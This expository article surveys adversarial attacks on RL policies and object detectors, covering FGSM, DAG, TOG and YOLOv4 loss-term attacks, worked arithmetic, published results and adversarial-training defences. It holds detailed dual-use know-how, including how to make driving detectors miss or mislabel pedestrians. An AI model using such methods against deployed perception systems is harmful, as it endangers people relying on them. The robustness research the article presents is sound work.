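In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Its policy takes an observation, such as a few frames of a video game, and gives a probability for each action. No one has labelled the correct action, so the objective must compare these probabilities with something other than a label.

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, assumed that a well-trained policy usually picks a good action. Their step raises the cross-entropy between the policy's output and a distribution that puts all its weight on the policy's own top action, which makes that action less likely.

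Huang and colleagues needed a substitute objective for DQN, one of their three training algorithms. A DQN estimates a Q-value for each action, the total future reward expected after taking it, and always picks the action with the largest Q-value. This choice is an argmax, which has zero gradient for almost every input. To compute the step, they applied a softmax to the Q-values and treated the results as probabilities. The policy still used the argmax when it played.

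They attacked policies trained with DQN, TRPO and A3C on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders). For each game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting weights and kept up to three of the best. The input was four greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels, scaled from 0 to 1, and each score was averaged over ten games. In many cases, a sign step with ε = 0.001 cut the score by half or more. DQN policies were the most vulnerable.

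An ε of 0.001 is a quarter of a grey level, so these perturbations are lost in an 8-bit image. The result shows how sensitive the networks are, but an attacker would need access to the numbers the software converts the frames into. Huang and colleagues also tested a version that limits the sum of all changes instead of the largest single change. It did the most damage of the norms they compared, and in Pong it added a fake ball below the real one.

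Errors also add up differently for a policy than for a classifier. A changed action leads to different later frames, so a single mistake may lose the whole game or have no effect. The score over the full game matters, but the tester usually can't differentiate through the game, so the objective covers only the current action. It makes the best action less likely without steering the policy towards the worst one. A targeted step towards the action with the lowest Q-value might do more harm.

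The tester can also choose when to attack. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) explored using the policy's estimate of future reward to decide when to add a perturbation in Pong. It also found that FGSM was far more effective than random noise, succeeding with much smaller perturbations.

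## A detection loss that lowers some class logits and raises others

A detection loss adds up one term for every candidate box, whereas a segmentation loss has one for every pixel. The tester chooses which boxes to count and, in each box, which classes to make less likely and which to make more likely. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) introduced the best-known loss of this kind in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*. They minimised it over many rounds, but a tester can also use its gradient for a single sign step.

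### Building the loss

The tester first runs the detector on the clean image and keeps the raw candidate boxes around real objects. In the version by Xie and colleagues, each box $n$ has a correct class $l_n$ and a wrong class $l'_n$ that the tester assigns to it. If $z_{n,c}$ is the logit of class $c$ in box $n$, the loss is

$$L = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(z_{n,\,l_n} - z_{n,\,l'_n}\right)$$

Each term in $L$ is the correct class's logit minus another class's logit, so the tester lowers $L$ by using a minus sign in the FGSM step, as in a targeted attack. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a benchmark for segmentation and detection models, uses the same sign for targeted FGSM.

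Some tests need several classes on each side. Let $D_n$ be the classes to lower in box $n$, $U_n$ the classes to raise, and $w_n$ the weight of the box:

$$L = \sum_n w_n\left(\frac{1}{|D_n|}\sum_{c\in D_n} z_{n,c} \;-\; \frac{1}{|U_n|}\sum_{c\in U_n} z_{n,c}\right)$$

Dividing by the number of classes balances the two groups. The COCO dataset has 80 classes, so with one class to lower and 79 to raise, a plain sum would give the classes to raise 79 times the total weight of the class to lower.

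In pseudocode:

```
x      = image / 255
z      = class logits of detector(x), before thresholding and NMS
keep   = boxes with IoU > 0.5 to a real object and a score above 0.1
for each object:
    for each kept box n around it:
        L_n = mean(z[n, down]) - mean(z[n, up])
    L_object = average of its L_n
L      = sum of L_object over the objects
g      = gradient of L with respect to x
x_adv  = clip(x - eps * sign(g), 0, 1)
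x_adv  = round(255 * x_adv) / 255
output = complete detector(x_adv), with thresholding and NMS
```

The code treats the list of boxes as fixed and differentiates only the logits.

### Which boxes to count

Xie and colleagues found that using only the 300 or so proposals from a two-stage detector's first stage isn't enough, because the perturbed image can produce different proposals that the network may classify correctly. They solved this by taking boxes more densely. *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (2019) describes the same problem and solves it the same way.

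To get more proposals, Xie and colleagues raised the IoU threshold of the first stage's NMS from 0.70 to 0.90, so that it deleted fewer overlapping ones. The average number of proposals per image rose from about 300 to about 3,000. Most possible object boxes were then within a few pixels of one that the loss counted, and a wrong label in one box tends to carry over to its close neighbours. When they varied the threshold, the attacked detectors' mAP fell as the number of proposals grew, and the attack took more rounds.

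Of the 3,000 boxes, they kept only those that overlapped a real object with an IoU above 0.1 and gave that object's class a score above 0.1. Other researchers used different criteria. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors*, Li, Bian and colleagues (2018) changed only small patches of background near the objects and counted boxes with more overlap. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection*, Wei, Liang and colleagues (2018) trained a network to produce perturbations and counted only confident proposals. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) attacked one object at a time and counted the boxes that the detector's training procedure would match to it.

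| Work | Boxes in the loss |
|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | IoU above 0.1 and a score above 0.1 for the correct class |
| Li and colleagues | IoU above 0.5 and a score above 0.1 for the correct class |
| Wei and colleagues | Proposals with a score of at least 0.7 |
| Dunnett and colleagues | Boxes matched to one chosen object |

A score threshold of 0.7 looks risky for a single step because it leaves out boxes that NMS currently suppresses in favor of higher-scoring ones, such as the second box around the bus in the earlier example.

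One-stage detectors and DETR-style models score the same grid positions or queries on every image, so they don't generate new proposals. They can still fail in this way, because a box that scored 0.08 on the clean image may score 0.4 on the perturbed one. The tester can check the new output for boxes that have the original label and weren't in the list. Adding them to the list and recomputing the step from the clean image requires one more gradient computation.

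Li and colleagues point out that the tester can use the detector's own output on the clean image as the ground truth, so this loss doesn't need human labels. This causes no zero-gradient problem, because the clean output only determines which boxes and classes enter the loss, and the loss doesn't measure a distance from that output.

### Which classes to lower and raise

For each image, Xie and colleagues assigned wrong classes by drawing a new random permutation that mapped no class to itself, so all the cats in one image got the same wrong label. Because the classes included "background", the loss was designed to make the detector miss some objects and mislabel others.

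*TOG* (2020), which describes a family of iterated attacks on detectors, chooses the class to raise more systematically, taking either the least likely class or the second most likely. The second most likely class is still a common choice. *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection* (2026) raises it in its mislabelling attack, and Li and colleagues raise it in each box.

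For a single step the runner-up is usually the better choice, since one step covers little distance. The logit gap is only half of the calculation, though. Under the linear approximation, the ε needed to make class $c$ overtake the correct class $y$ in one box is

$$\epsilon_c = \frac{z_y - z_c}{\|\nabla_x(z_y - z_c)\|_1}$$

A class with a larger gap than the runner-up can still be easier to reach if its gradient is much larger. Finding the easiest class this way requires computing a separate gradient for each class, which is practical for a few boxes but not for thousands.

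Sets of classes are useful when the tester cares about a type of error. For a driving system, the classes to lower could be person, bicycle and motorcycle, and the classes to raise could be anything a car may safely ignore. Averages can then mislead. Suppose a box has logits of 4 for person, −3 for bicycle and −2 for motorcycle. A step that pushes the bicycle logit down to −9 lowers the average by 2, but the detector still finds a person. A smooth version of the maximum avoids this:

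$$L_n = \ln\sum_{c\in D_n} e^{z_{n,c}} \;-\; \ln\sum_{c\in U_n} e^{z_{n,c}}$$

The gradient of the first term weights each class in proportion to $e^{z}$, so the person logit gets more than 99% of the total weight. If the detector uses softmax, $L_n$ is also the logarithm of a ratio, the total probability of the classes to lower divided by that of the classes to raise.

To make an object vanish, the tester can put the background class in $U_n$. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) treat a disappearance attack as a misclassification attack whose target class is the background. To do the reverse and create objects that aren't there, Li and colleagues take boxes that overlap no real object and raise the strongest object class in each, so that it overtakes "background". Xie and colleagues excluded boxes whose correct label was "background" from their attack, so their loss isn't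 designed to create false detections in empty areas.

### Softmax and sigmoid heads

On a softmax head, adding the same number to every logit in a box doesn't change the probabilities. It doesn't change the loss either if the loss's weights add up to zero within each box, as they do in the general formula when both sets contain classes. With plain sums, the weights may not add up to zero. For example, with one class to lower and two to raise, the weights are 1, −1 and −1, so the loss falls when all the logits rise by the same amount, even though the probabilities stay the same.

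A sigmoid head scores each class separately, so the label also depends on a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a logit of 0, and a threshold of 0.25 to a logit of −1.10. Suppose a step leaves a box with logits of 1.10 for cat and 1.20 for dog. On a softmax head with only these two classes, cat has a probability of 0.475, so the label is dog. On a sigmoid head, the scores are 0.75 for cat and 0.77 for dog, and software that reports every class above 0.5 will report both cat and dog for this box.

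A relabelling test on a sigmoid head must therefore push the old class below the threshold and lift the new one above it. Sigmoid heads often have no background logit, so to hide an object, the tester lowers all the object classes and leaves $U_n$ empty.

*BadDet+* shows how often a detector can report both labels for the same object. It studies backdoors, which an attacker plants during training and later triggers with a visible marker. With an earlier backdoor method, FCOS, a one-stage detector with a sigmoid head, reported the attacker's class on 99.45% of marked COCO objects but still reported the true class on 75.94%. Faster R-CNN, which uses softmax, still reported the true class on 44.74%, because separate boxes around one object can have different labels. These attacks change the model rather than the image, but a sign step that relabels only some of an object's boxes would also leave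 both labels in the output.

For softmax heads, Dunnett and colleagues replace the true class's logit with its log-odds against all the other classes:

$$s_{n,y} = z_{n,y} - \ln\sum_{c\ne y} e^{z_{n,c}}$$

The log-odds of the true class are the smooth-maximum loss with the true class in $D_n$ and every other class in $U_n$. For a single box, lowering the log-odds gives the same sign step as raising the cross-entropy, because the cross-entropy gradient is the log-odds gradient times $-(1 - p_y)$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the true class. With many boxes, this factor makes cross-entropy give more weight to boxes that are already wrong, as it does to misclassified pixels in segmentation, while the log-odds give every box a weight of 1.

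Cross-entropy on a sigmoid head has a different weakness, which *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* analyses. Its derivative is $\sigma(z_y) - 1$ for the true class and $\sigma(z_c)$ for each wrong one, where σ is the sigmoid. Take a COCO detector that gives the true class a logit of 3 and the other 79 classes a logit of −4. The true class then has a weight of −0.05, while the wrong classes have 0.018 each, or 1.42 in total. Raising this loss mostly lifts 79 unlikely classes a little, and no single one of them may reach the threshold. (Many detectors use modified versions of this loss with other weights.)

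### Two boxes that share three pixels

An example image has three pixels and two candidate boxes, A and B, each around a cat. The tester wants the "dog" logit to exceed the "cat" logit in both boxes, with ε = 0.1. To keep the arithmetic exact, we assume all logits are linear in the pixels and ignore the limits of the pixel range.

| | Logit | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| A, cat | 1.20 | (1, −1, −1) |
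| A, dog | 1.00 | (−1, 1, 0) |
| B, cat | 1.02 | (−1, 0, 2) |
| B, dog | 0.80 | (0, 1, 0) |

The gradient of cat minus dog is (2, −2, −1) for A and (−1, −1, 2) for B. Their sum is (1, −3, 1), so the downhill step is (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1). In A, this step lowers cat to 1.10 and raises dog to 1.20, which changes the label. In B, it lowers cat to 0.92 and raises dog to 0.90, so cat stays ahead by 0.02.

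A small ε is enough to fool either box separately. By the formula for $\epsilon_c$, A needs an ε just above 0.2/5 = 0.04 and B one just above 0.22/4 = 0.055. But A's label changes most easily if the first pixel gets darker and the third gets brighter, and B's if both pixels move the opposite way. At each of these pixels, the larger gradient determines the sign of the sum, and the pixel moves by the full ε in the direction that sign gives.

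The change (−0.06, +0.1, −0.1) changes the labels of both boxes. A ends with 1.14 for cat and 1.16 for dog, and B with 0.88 for cat and 0.90 for dog. This moves the first pixel less than the sign step did and the other two by the same amount. With those two changes fixed, the first pixel has to change by between −0.08 and −0.05, so a step of 0.1 is too large. None of the eight ways to move all three pixels by exactly 0.1 changes both labels.

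A tester who looks only at the loss would prefer the sign step, which is the worse perturbation. The sign step lowers $L$ from 0.42 to −0.08, while the smaller change lowers it only to −0.04. The sign step reaches the lowest possible sum, as it was derived to do, but a lower sum doesn't necessarily mean more wrong labels.

A larger ε would also solve the problem. The sign step changes both labels once ε exceeds 0.11, whereas the best possible perturbation needs only about 0.092. The difference is small here, but it could be larger in a real image, which may have hundreds of counted boxes that share pixels.

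### When one term dominates

Changing the weights in this example only changes which box the step fools. If B's term has a weight $w$, the summed gradient is

$$(2 - w,\; -2 - w,\; 2w - 1)$$

For any $w$ below 2, the step changes A's label and not B's. From 2 upwards, it changes B's and not A's.

A loss often weights objects unequally by accident. If a bus fills half the picture, it may have 60 candidate boxes, while a distant cyclist has 3. A plain sum over the boxes then gives the bus twenty times as many terms, and the step may not change the cyclist's label. Averaging over the boxes of each object, as in the pseudocode, removes this imbalance. The objects' gradients can still differ in size, so it is worth comparing them before the step.

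When the test concerns only one object, the simplest remedy is to leave the others out. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* gives a bound on how much the others can interfere. Let $g$ be the gradient from the target's boxes and $h$ the gradient from everything else. If the length of $h$ is at most β times that of $g$, and their dot product is at most $\rho\|g\|_2^2$ in size, with ρ between 0 and 1, then

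$$\cos(g,\; g+h) \ge \frac{1-\rho}{1+\beta}$$

If $h$ is perpendicular to $g$ and five times as long, the bound is 0.17 and the actual cosine is 0.20, so the combined gradient is almost perpendicular to the direction that would fool the target.

*On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* (2024) argues similarly, but without the algebra, that the more loss terms an attack has to change, the less likely one perturbation is to move them all in the intended direction. It hypothesizes that attacks aimed at a single object succeed more often against that object than attacks aimed at the whole image.

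### Logits that keep growing after the label has changed

A logit has no upper limit. Once a box's "dog" logit exceeds its "cat" logit, the label is wrong, but the loss can keep falling if the dog logit rises further. A very low loss may therefore come from a few boxes with very large dog logits while other boxes keep their correct labels.

The three-pixel example shows how this harms an iterated attack. Suppose that after the first step, the tester takes more sign steps on the same sum and clips each result to within 0.1 of the original. The gradient is still (1, −3, 1), so the perturbation stays at (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1) at every later step. Box A is already classified as a dog, but its term in the sum still pushes the first pixel in the direction that favors that label.

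If the tester drops A from the sum after the first step, B's gradient alone determines the direction of the next step. One more sign step of 0.03, clipped to the same limit, moves the first pixel back to −0.07 and leaves the others at their limits. Cat minus dog is then −0.04 in A and −0.01 in B, so both labels have changed within ε = 0.1.

A hinge has the same effect without an explicit list of finished boxes. It replaces each term with

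$$\max(0,\; z_{n,l_n} - z_{n,l'_n} + \kappa)$$

where κ is the lead that the wrong class should reach before the box stops counting. On a sigmoid head, one hinge for each threshold does the job better, since the old class may remain visible after the new one overtakes it.

Neither device helps a single sign step much. The tester computes the gradient only once, at the clean image, where most labels are still correct and their hinges are active. Both boxes in the example would have a weight of 1, so the step would be the same as before. The only benefit is that boxes already mislabeled on the clean image drop out, provided κ is small.

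Dunnett and colleagues use a smooth hinge, the softplus function $\ln(1+e^t)$, and apply it to scores rather than logits. To hide an object, they lower

$$\ln\left(1 + e^{\,s_{\max} - \tau}\right)$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the highest class score in the box and τ is the confidence threshold. To relabel it, they lower the same function of $\tau - s_{\text{oth}}$, where $s_{\text{oth}}$ is the highest wrong score. An extra term encourages one dominant wrong class instead of several weak ones. Because they don't know which type of attack they are looking for, they mix the two objectives and give more weight to whichever is closer to success in each box.

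They choose softplus because its gradient is never zero. However, the scores come from a sigmoid, which is nearly flat at both ends. With τ = 0.5, a box that scores 0.99 has only about a twentieth of the influence on the logits of a box that scores 0.5, so the most confident detections would count least in a sum over many boxes. Applying softplus to the logit minus the threshold's logit keeps the weight of confident boxes close to 1 and still reduces the weight of boxes toward zero once their scores fall well below the threshold.

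The perturbations were meant to repair backdoored detectors by training them on the perturbed images. Each perturbation took 30 sign steps of 2/255 with ε = 8/255. After repair on the Pascal VOC photographs, the backdoor's median success rate was about 36% lower with the threshold-based objective than with the ordinary classification loss. On traffic signs, the two objectives worked about equally well. These results suggest that an objective tied to the thresholds can find more relevant perturbations, but they are indirect evidence about attack strength, and the experiments did not test a single-step attack.

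### Dense Adversary Generation

The attack that Xie and colleagues built on their loss is called Dense Adversary Generation (DAG). DAG isn't FGSM. Each round goes as follows:

1. Find the counted boxes that still have their original label.
2. Add up the gradients of wrong-class logit minus correct-class logit over those boxes only. Call the sum $r$.
3. Rescale it so that its largest entry is γ = 0.5 grey levels, and add it to the image:

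$$r' = \frac{\gamma}{\|r\|_\infty}\,r$$

DAG stops when no counted box still has its original label, or after 150 rounds on a detector (200 on a segmentation model). A box counts as finished if any wrong class has the highest score, even if it isn't the class the attack assigned.

The rescaling keeps the proportions of the gradient, so most pixels move by less than half a level in each round, whereas a sign step would move them all by the same amount. DAG also limits the change in each round but sets no ε for the finished image, so the total change can grow with the number of rounds.

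The table below shows DAG on the three-pixel example, with 0.03 as the largest change per round. The last two columns give cat's lead over dog.

| Round | Boxes in the sum | Total change | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (0, 0, 0) | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 1 | A, B | (−0.01, 0.03, −0.01) | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 2 | A, B | (−0.02, 0.06, −0.02) | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 3 | A, B | (−0.03, 0.09, −0.03) | −0.01 | 0.10 |
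| 4 | B | (−0.015, 0.105, −0.06) | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 5 | A, B | (−0.025, 0.135, −0.07) | −0.05 | −0.03 |

A drops out of the sum after round 3. In round 4, while DAG changes the image to mislabel B, A is classified as a cat again and returns to the sum. Both labels are wrong after round 5. The second pixel has moved by 0.135, more than the limit of 0.1 that applied to the sign step.

Xie and colleagues tested DAG on four versions of Faster R-CNN, using the 4,952 test images of Pascal VOC 2007. Each version used either ZFNet or the deeper VGG-16 as its base network, and was trained on images from either 2007 alone or both 2007 and 2012.

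| Base network and training images | Clean mAP | After DAG | After shuffled DAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFNet, 2007 | 58.70% | 3.61% | 58.33% |
| ZFNet, 2007 and 2012 | 61.07% | 1.95% | 60.94% |
| VGG-16, 2007 | 69.14% | 5.92% | 68.68% |
| VGG-16, 2007 and 2012 | 72.07% | 3.36% | 71.97% |

The last column shows mAP when the rows and columns of each perturbation are shuffled at random before it is added to the image. The shuffled perturbation has the same values and the same size in every norm but hardly lowers mAP, so the damage depends on where the changes are. Training on more images didn't protect the detectors, since both networks trained that way had a lower mAP after the attack than their counterparts.

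Wei and colleagues ran DAG on their own Faster R-CNN and got nearly the same result, a fall from 0.70 to 0.05, at 9.3 seconds per image. In the original experiments, DAG took an average of 41 rounds for the VGG-16 detector trained on the 2007 images and 47 for its ZFNet counterpart. Wei and colleagues write that it often needs 150 to 200 rounds, as Xie and colleagues' introduction also suggests, but those figures are the maximum numbers of rounds allowed. Fewer than 1% of images reached the limit with boxes left over.

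For that VGG-16 detector, DAG's reported perturbation size works out to a root-mean-square change of about 0.2 grey levels per input value, whereas a sign step with ε = 8/255 changes nearly every value by 8 levels. Rounding to 8 bits would remove most of DAG's changes, so an attack that works on the unrounded image in memory may fail on the saved file.

### Transfer between networks

Xie and colleagues also tested each perturbation on other detectors, including R-FCN (another two-stage design) with a ResNet-101 base network. The table gives mAP in per cent, with rows labelled by the source of the perturbation. "07+12" means training on images from both years.

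| Perturbation from | ZFNet 07 | ZFNet 07+12 | VGG-16 07 | VGG-16 07+12 | R-FCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.70 | 61.07 | 69.14 | 72.07 | 78.06 |
| ZFNet 07 | 3.61 | 22.15 | 66.01 | 69.47 | 75.87 |
| ZFNet 07+12 | 13.14 | 1.95 | 64.61 | 68.17 | 74.68 |
| VGG-16 07 | 56.41 | 59.31 | 5.92 | 48.05 | 74.79 |
| VGG-16 07+12 | 56.09 | 58.58 | 31.84 | 3.36 | 72.78 |
| Sum of both 07+12 | 13.15 | 2.13 | 28.92 | 4.28 | 67.25 |

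The perturbations transferred well between detectors with the same base network and poorly otherwise. Adding two perturbations together strengthened the attack on R-FCN, which lost 10.8 points. R-FCN lost only 0.35 points when the sum was shuffled, so the sum's larger size doesn't explain the drop.

The base network affected how well perturbations transferred, even across tasks. On a separate set of images, a perturbation made on a VGG-based segmentation model lowered the VGG-16 detector's mAP from 68.88% to 56.33%. This was a larger drop than either ZFNet perturbation caused, although those were made on detectors.

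However, a shared base network doesn't guarantee that an attack transfers. Wei and colleagues tried DAG's images on SSD300, a one-stage detector that also uses VGG-16, and the detector's mAP fell only from 0.68 to 0.64. They then trained a generator network with DAG's class loss plus a second loss that disrupts the feature maps in the middle of VGG-16. The generator's perturbations lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP to 0.05, as DAG's had, and SSD300's to 0.20. Each perturbation took 0.01 seconds to generate. A loss on class logits alone seems a poor choice for testing a detector whose gradients are unavailable.

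### What a single step achieves

There seems to be no published mAP for a single sign step on a sum of logit differences over many boxes. DAG takes dozens of iterations, and the attacks in *TOG* are also iterative.

In the nearest experiment, Zhang and Wang (2019, *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*) took one step, limited to 8 grey levels, on the ordinary classification loss of a one-stage detector. Label accuracy and the overlap between boxes and real objects both got worse. They measured this before NMS, on boxes that started close to a real object, so the result is weak evidence of what a user would see. The loss was also untargeted, with no assigned classes to raise.

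*Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (2022) reports another single-step test, which applied FGSM to the classification loss of a YOLO detector. The detector's mAP on clean driving images was 80.10%, and the attack lowered it by only 0.97 points at ε = 2 and by 9.65 points at ε = 8.

Wei and colleagues show four images made with DAG, which took 1, 81, 133 and 41 rounds. The first, a picture of a cat, needed one change of at most half a grey level. To first order, a sign step of the same maximum size lowers the summed loss at least as much, so one sign step probably comes close to succeeding on an image like this. It could still fail on a box, as it did in the three-pixel example.

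The other three images don't show that a single step would fail. Each round of DAG changes the image very little, so a sign step of 8 levels moves most pixels much further than dozens of rounds do. But the gradient at the clean image may not predict well how the loss changes over that distance, and DAG can correct its direction after every round. A tester can measure how much these corrections help by comparing one sign step with ten short ones under the same ε, using the same boxes and dropping each box once its label has changed.

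## Objectness, box position and the detector's other loss terms

A sign step that changes an object's label usually leaves its box in place, so a car whose detector labels a bus as a truck can still brake for it. Often the step doesn't even change the label. A YOLO detector multiplies each class probability by the box's objectness, so a bus with an objectness of 0.9 and a class probability of 0.95 scores 0.855. If a step cuts the class probability to 0.6, the score is still 0.54, well above a threshold of 0.25. To hide the bus through its class scores, the step must get the probability of every class below about 0.28. Pushing the objectness below 0.25 hides the bus whatever the class probabilities are.

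### The three loss terms

Detectors learn whether a box holds an object, where the object is and what it is by minimising a sum of losses. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, Choi and Tian set out three such losses for YOLOv4, a one-stage detector. If $C_k$ is the predicted objectness of box $k$, the objectness loss is

$$L_{\text{obj}} = -\sum_{k\in O}\ln C_k \;-\; \lambda\sum_{k\in E}\ln(1-C_k)$$

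where $O$ contains the boxes that the training procedure assigns to real objects, $E$ contains the empty ones, and λ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of the empty boxes. (The paper prints the prediction and the label in each other's places, which would require the logarithm of zero.)

Raising this loss lowers the objectness of real objects and raises it in empty areas, so real detections can disappear and false ones can appear. The derivative with respect to a box's objectness logit is $C_k - 1$ for a real object and $\lambda C_k$ for an empty box. A YOLOv4 model with a 416-by-416 input scores 10,647 boxes. Suppose 10 of them hold objects and score 0.95, the rest score 0.001, and λ is 1. The absolute derivatives then sum to 0.5 for the real objects and 10.6 for the empty boxes, so a step meant to hide objects may mostly create false detections.

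The localisation loss compares a predicted box with the true one:

$$L_{\text{loc}} = 1 - \text{IoU} + \frac{d^2}{c^2} + \alpha v$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two centres, $c$ is the diagonal of the smallest box that encloses both, $v$ measures the difference in aspect ratio, and α is its weight. For the 100-pixel box from earlier that sits 20 pixels off, the loss is 0.333 + 0.016 + 0 ≈ 0.35. Raising the loss moves, stretches or shrinks the box. When the detector's own clean boxes are the reference, this loss has the same zero-gradient problem as the regression losses described earlier.

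The classification loss is a cross-entropy on a sigmoid for each class, so raising it lowers the correct class's score and raises the others. Like the localisation loss, it covers only the boxes in $O$, usually one or a few per object, whereas the objectness loss covers every box. The classification loss therefore leaves out neighbouring boxes that NMS currently deletes. If the attack succeeds on the boxes in $O$, NMS can keep one of these neighbours instead, with the correct label and position.

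### Attacking YOLOv4 one term at a time

Choi and Tian trained YOLOv4 on two sets of driving-related images. The first was 7,481 labelled KITTI images, split evenly between training and validation, with the classes car, cyclist and pedestrian. The second was a subset of COCO with eight classes, including bus and stop sign, and 3,028 test images. They attacked each loss separately and then the sum of the losses, with FGSM and with ten PGD steps of one grey level, and measured mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Clean mAP was 80.10% on KITTI and 66.10% on the COCO subset. Each cell below gives the drop in mAP, in percentage points, under FGSM and then under PGD, with ε in grey levels.

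| Images | ε | Classification | Localisation | Objectness | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 2 | 0.97 / 0.87 | 0.98 / 1.22 | 10.49 / 42.64 | 8.42 / 42.44 |
| KITTI | 4 | 3.15 / 2.64 | 3.20 / 4.11 | 16.85 / 51.67 | 13.88 / 51.47 |
| KITTI | 6 | 5.65 / 5.91 | 6.08 / 7.00 | 22.53 / 54.39 | 17.88 / 54.17 |
| KITTI | 8 | 9.65 / 9.59 | 10.44 / 10.66 | 27.31 / 55.83 | 22.04 / 55.48 |
| COCO subset | 2 | 0.22 / 0.15 | 0.31 / 0.19 | 7.49 / 37.55 | 7.42 / 36.55 |
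| COCO subset | 4 | 0.95 / 0.77 | 1.01 / 0.70 | 9.74 / 43.93 | 9.40 / 43.84 |
| COCO subset | 6 | 1.86 / 2.26 | 1.85 / 1.88 | 10.97 / 45.69 | 10.54 / 45.31 |
| COCO subset | 8 | 3.22 / 3.58 | 3.30 / 3.24 | 12.45 / 47.08 | 12.33 / 46.88 |

Attacking the objectness term did by far the most damage of any single loss term. The abstract's claim that this attack is "45.17% and 43.50% more effective" than attacks on the other two losses refers to differences in mAP points under PGD at ε = 8. In relative terms, the objectness attack reduced mAP by about 5 and 13 times as much.

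With the classification loss, ten steps never gained more than 0.4 points over one step and usually did slightly less damage, so FGSM's weak result there comes from the objective, not the single step. With objectness, the single step did limit the attack, and ten steps at ε = 2 did more damage than one step at ε = 8. Testing with FGSM alone on the COCO subset would have given an mAP of about 54% for a detector that PGD reduces to 19%.

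Choi and Tian suggest that objectness matters so much because the class and position outputs depend on it. The number of boxes each loss covers may also matter. Choi and Tian's example images show many false detections under the objectness attack, as expected from the weights of the empty boxes.

The scoring rule can also hide the effect of the localisation attack. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, a box 100 pixels wide can move sideways by up to 33 pixels and still count as correct, so the small drops in score don't show that the positions were stable.

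### Terms that pull in different directions

On KITTI at ε = 8, a single step on all three losses did less damage than a step on objectness alone. At each pixel the terms compete for one sign, as candidate boxes do, so adding a term can weaken the attack. To first order, a sign step on the classification loss changes the localisation loss by

$$\epsilon \sum_i \text{sign}(g^{\text{cls}}_i)\, g^{\text{loc}}_i$$

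which is close to zero if the two gradients are unrelated and negative if they conflict.

Choi and Tian looked for such conflicts by using each loss to generate many adversarial examples of the same KITTI image. They plotted the examples with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points onto a plane. The classification and localisation examples formed separate groups, and the objectness examples partly overlapped both. Zhang and Wang had earlier found that classification and localisation gradients were misaligned in general object detection.

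The plot is weak evidence, since t-SNE mainly preserves which points are neighbours and can separate groups whose directions differ only slightly. Choi and Tian also acknowledge that one perturbation might still attack both outputs. Evaluating the sum above on a few hundred images would be a more direct check, and it needs only the gradients that the test already computes. A simpler check is to count the pixels where the two sign steps agree, which would be about half of all pixels if the gradients were unrelated.

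### Training on the most damaging of three steps

The defence in the same paper makes three FGSM versions of each training image, one per loss, with ε = 4 and a random start. It then trains on the clean image and the version with the highest total loss. Choi and Tian compared this with training on a single type of example, with training on the summed loss, and with Zhang and Wang's method, which chooses between classification and localisation examples. The table gives mAP under ten PGD steps on the objectness loss at ε = 4.

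| Examples used in training | KITTI | COCO subset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.43% | 22.17% |
| Localisation | 37.86% | 33.23% |
| Classification | 39.29% | 31.71% |
| Objectness | 49.43% | 33.30% |
| Summed loss | 39.65% | 34.58% |
| Worse of classification and localisation | 36.13% | 33.26% |
| Worst of all three | 42.26% | 34.77% |

Every kind of adversarial training helped, even against examples that had barely hurt the undefended model. Training on objectness examples gave by far the best result on KITTI. On the COCO subset, the proposed method beat ordinary adversarial training on the summed loss by only 0.19 points, too little to justify computing the extra gradients. Choi and Tian think classification and localisation conflict more on KITTI, so that a model there gains by ignoring both. They do not report the defended models' mAP on clean images, so how much ordinary accuracy those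 models lost is unknown. They also tested only at the ε used in training.

### Changing the labels instead of the loss

A tester can target a particular kind of error by computing these losses with false labels. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes the TOG attacks this way. Each attack takes ten sign steps within ε = 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale, about 8 grey levels.

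| Goal | Labels given to the loss | Loss | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | The real objects | All three | Raise |
| Objects vanish | No objects | Objectness | Lower |
| False objects appear | No objects | Objectness | Raise |
| Objects get a chosen wrong label | The real boxes with the wrong class | All three | Lower |

If the labels contain no objects, every box counts as empty. Without the constant λ, the loss is $-\sum_k \ln(1-C_k)$, and its derivative with respect to each objectness logit is $C_k$. A detected object that scores 0.95 therefore has a weight of 0.95 in the gradient, compared with 0.05 when the tester raises the loss for the true labels. This makes the empty label set a good choice for hiding objects with one step.

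This loss is a poor choice for making the detector report false objects in a single step. At the clean image, the gradient is the same whether the goal is to add objects or to make them vanish, so the step that adds them is the vanishing step with its sign reversed, and the largest weights go to boxes that already hold objects. This matters less over ten steps, because a false box gains weight as its score rises. For a single step, the tester could instead raise the sum of the objectness logits over empty boxes only, which gives each of them a weight of 1.

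Chow and colleagues tested the attacks on Pascal VOC. The untargeted attack cut the mAP of a YOLOv3 detector from 83.43% to 0.56% and of Faster R-CNN from 67.37% to 2.64%. The vanishing attack cut them to 0.32% and 0.14%, and the inventing attack to 0.25% and 1.24%. An mAP this low can result from either an empty output or one full of false boxes, but the number of detections fell sharply under the vanishing attack and rose sharply under the inventing attack.

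The mislabelling attack reduced the mAP of these two detectors to below 4%, whether it targeted the most likely wrong class or the least likely one. When it targeted the least likely class, nearly every object got a wrong label, but fewer than 80% got the intended one.

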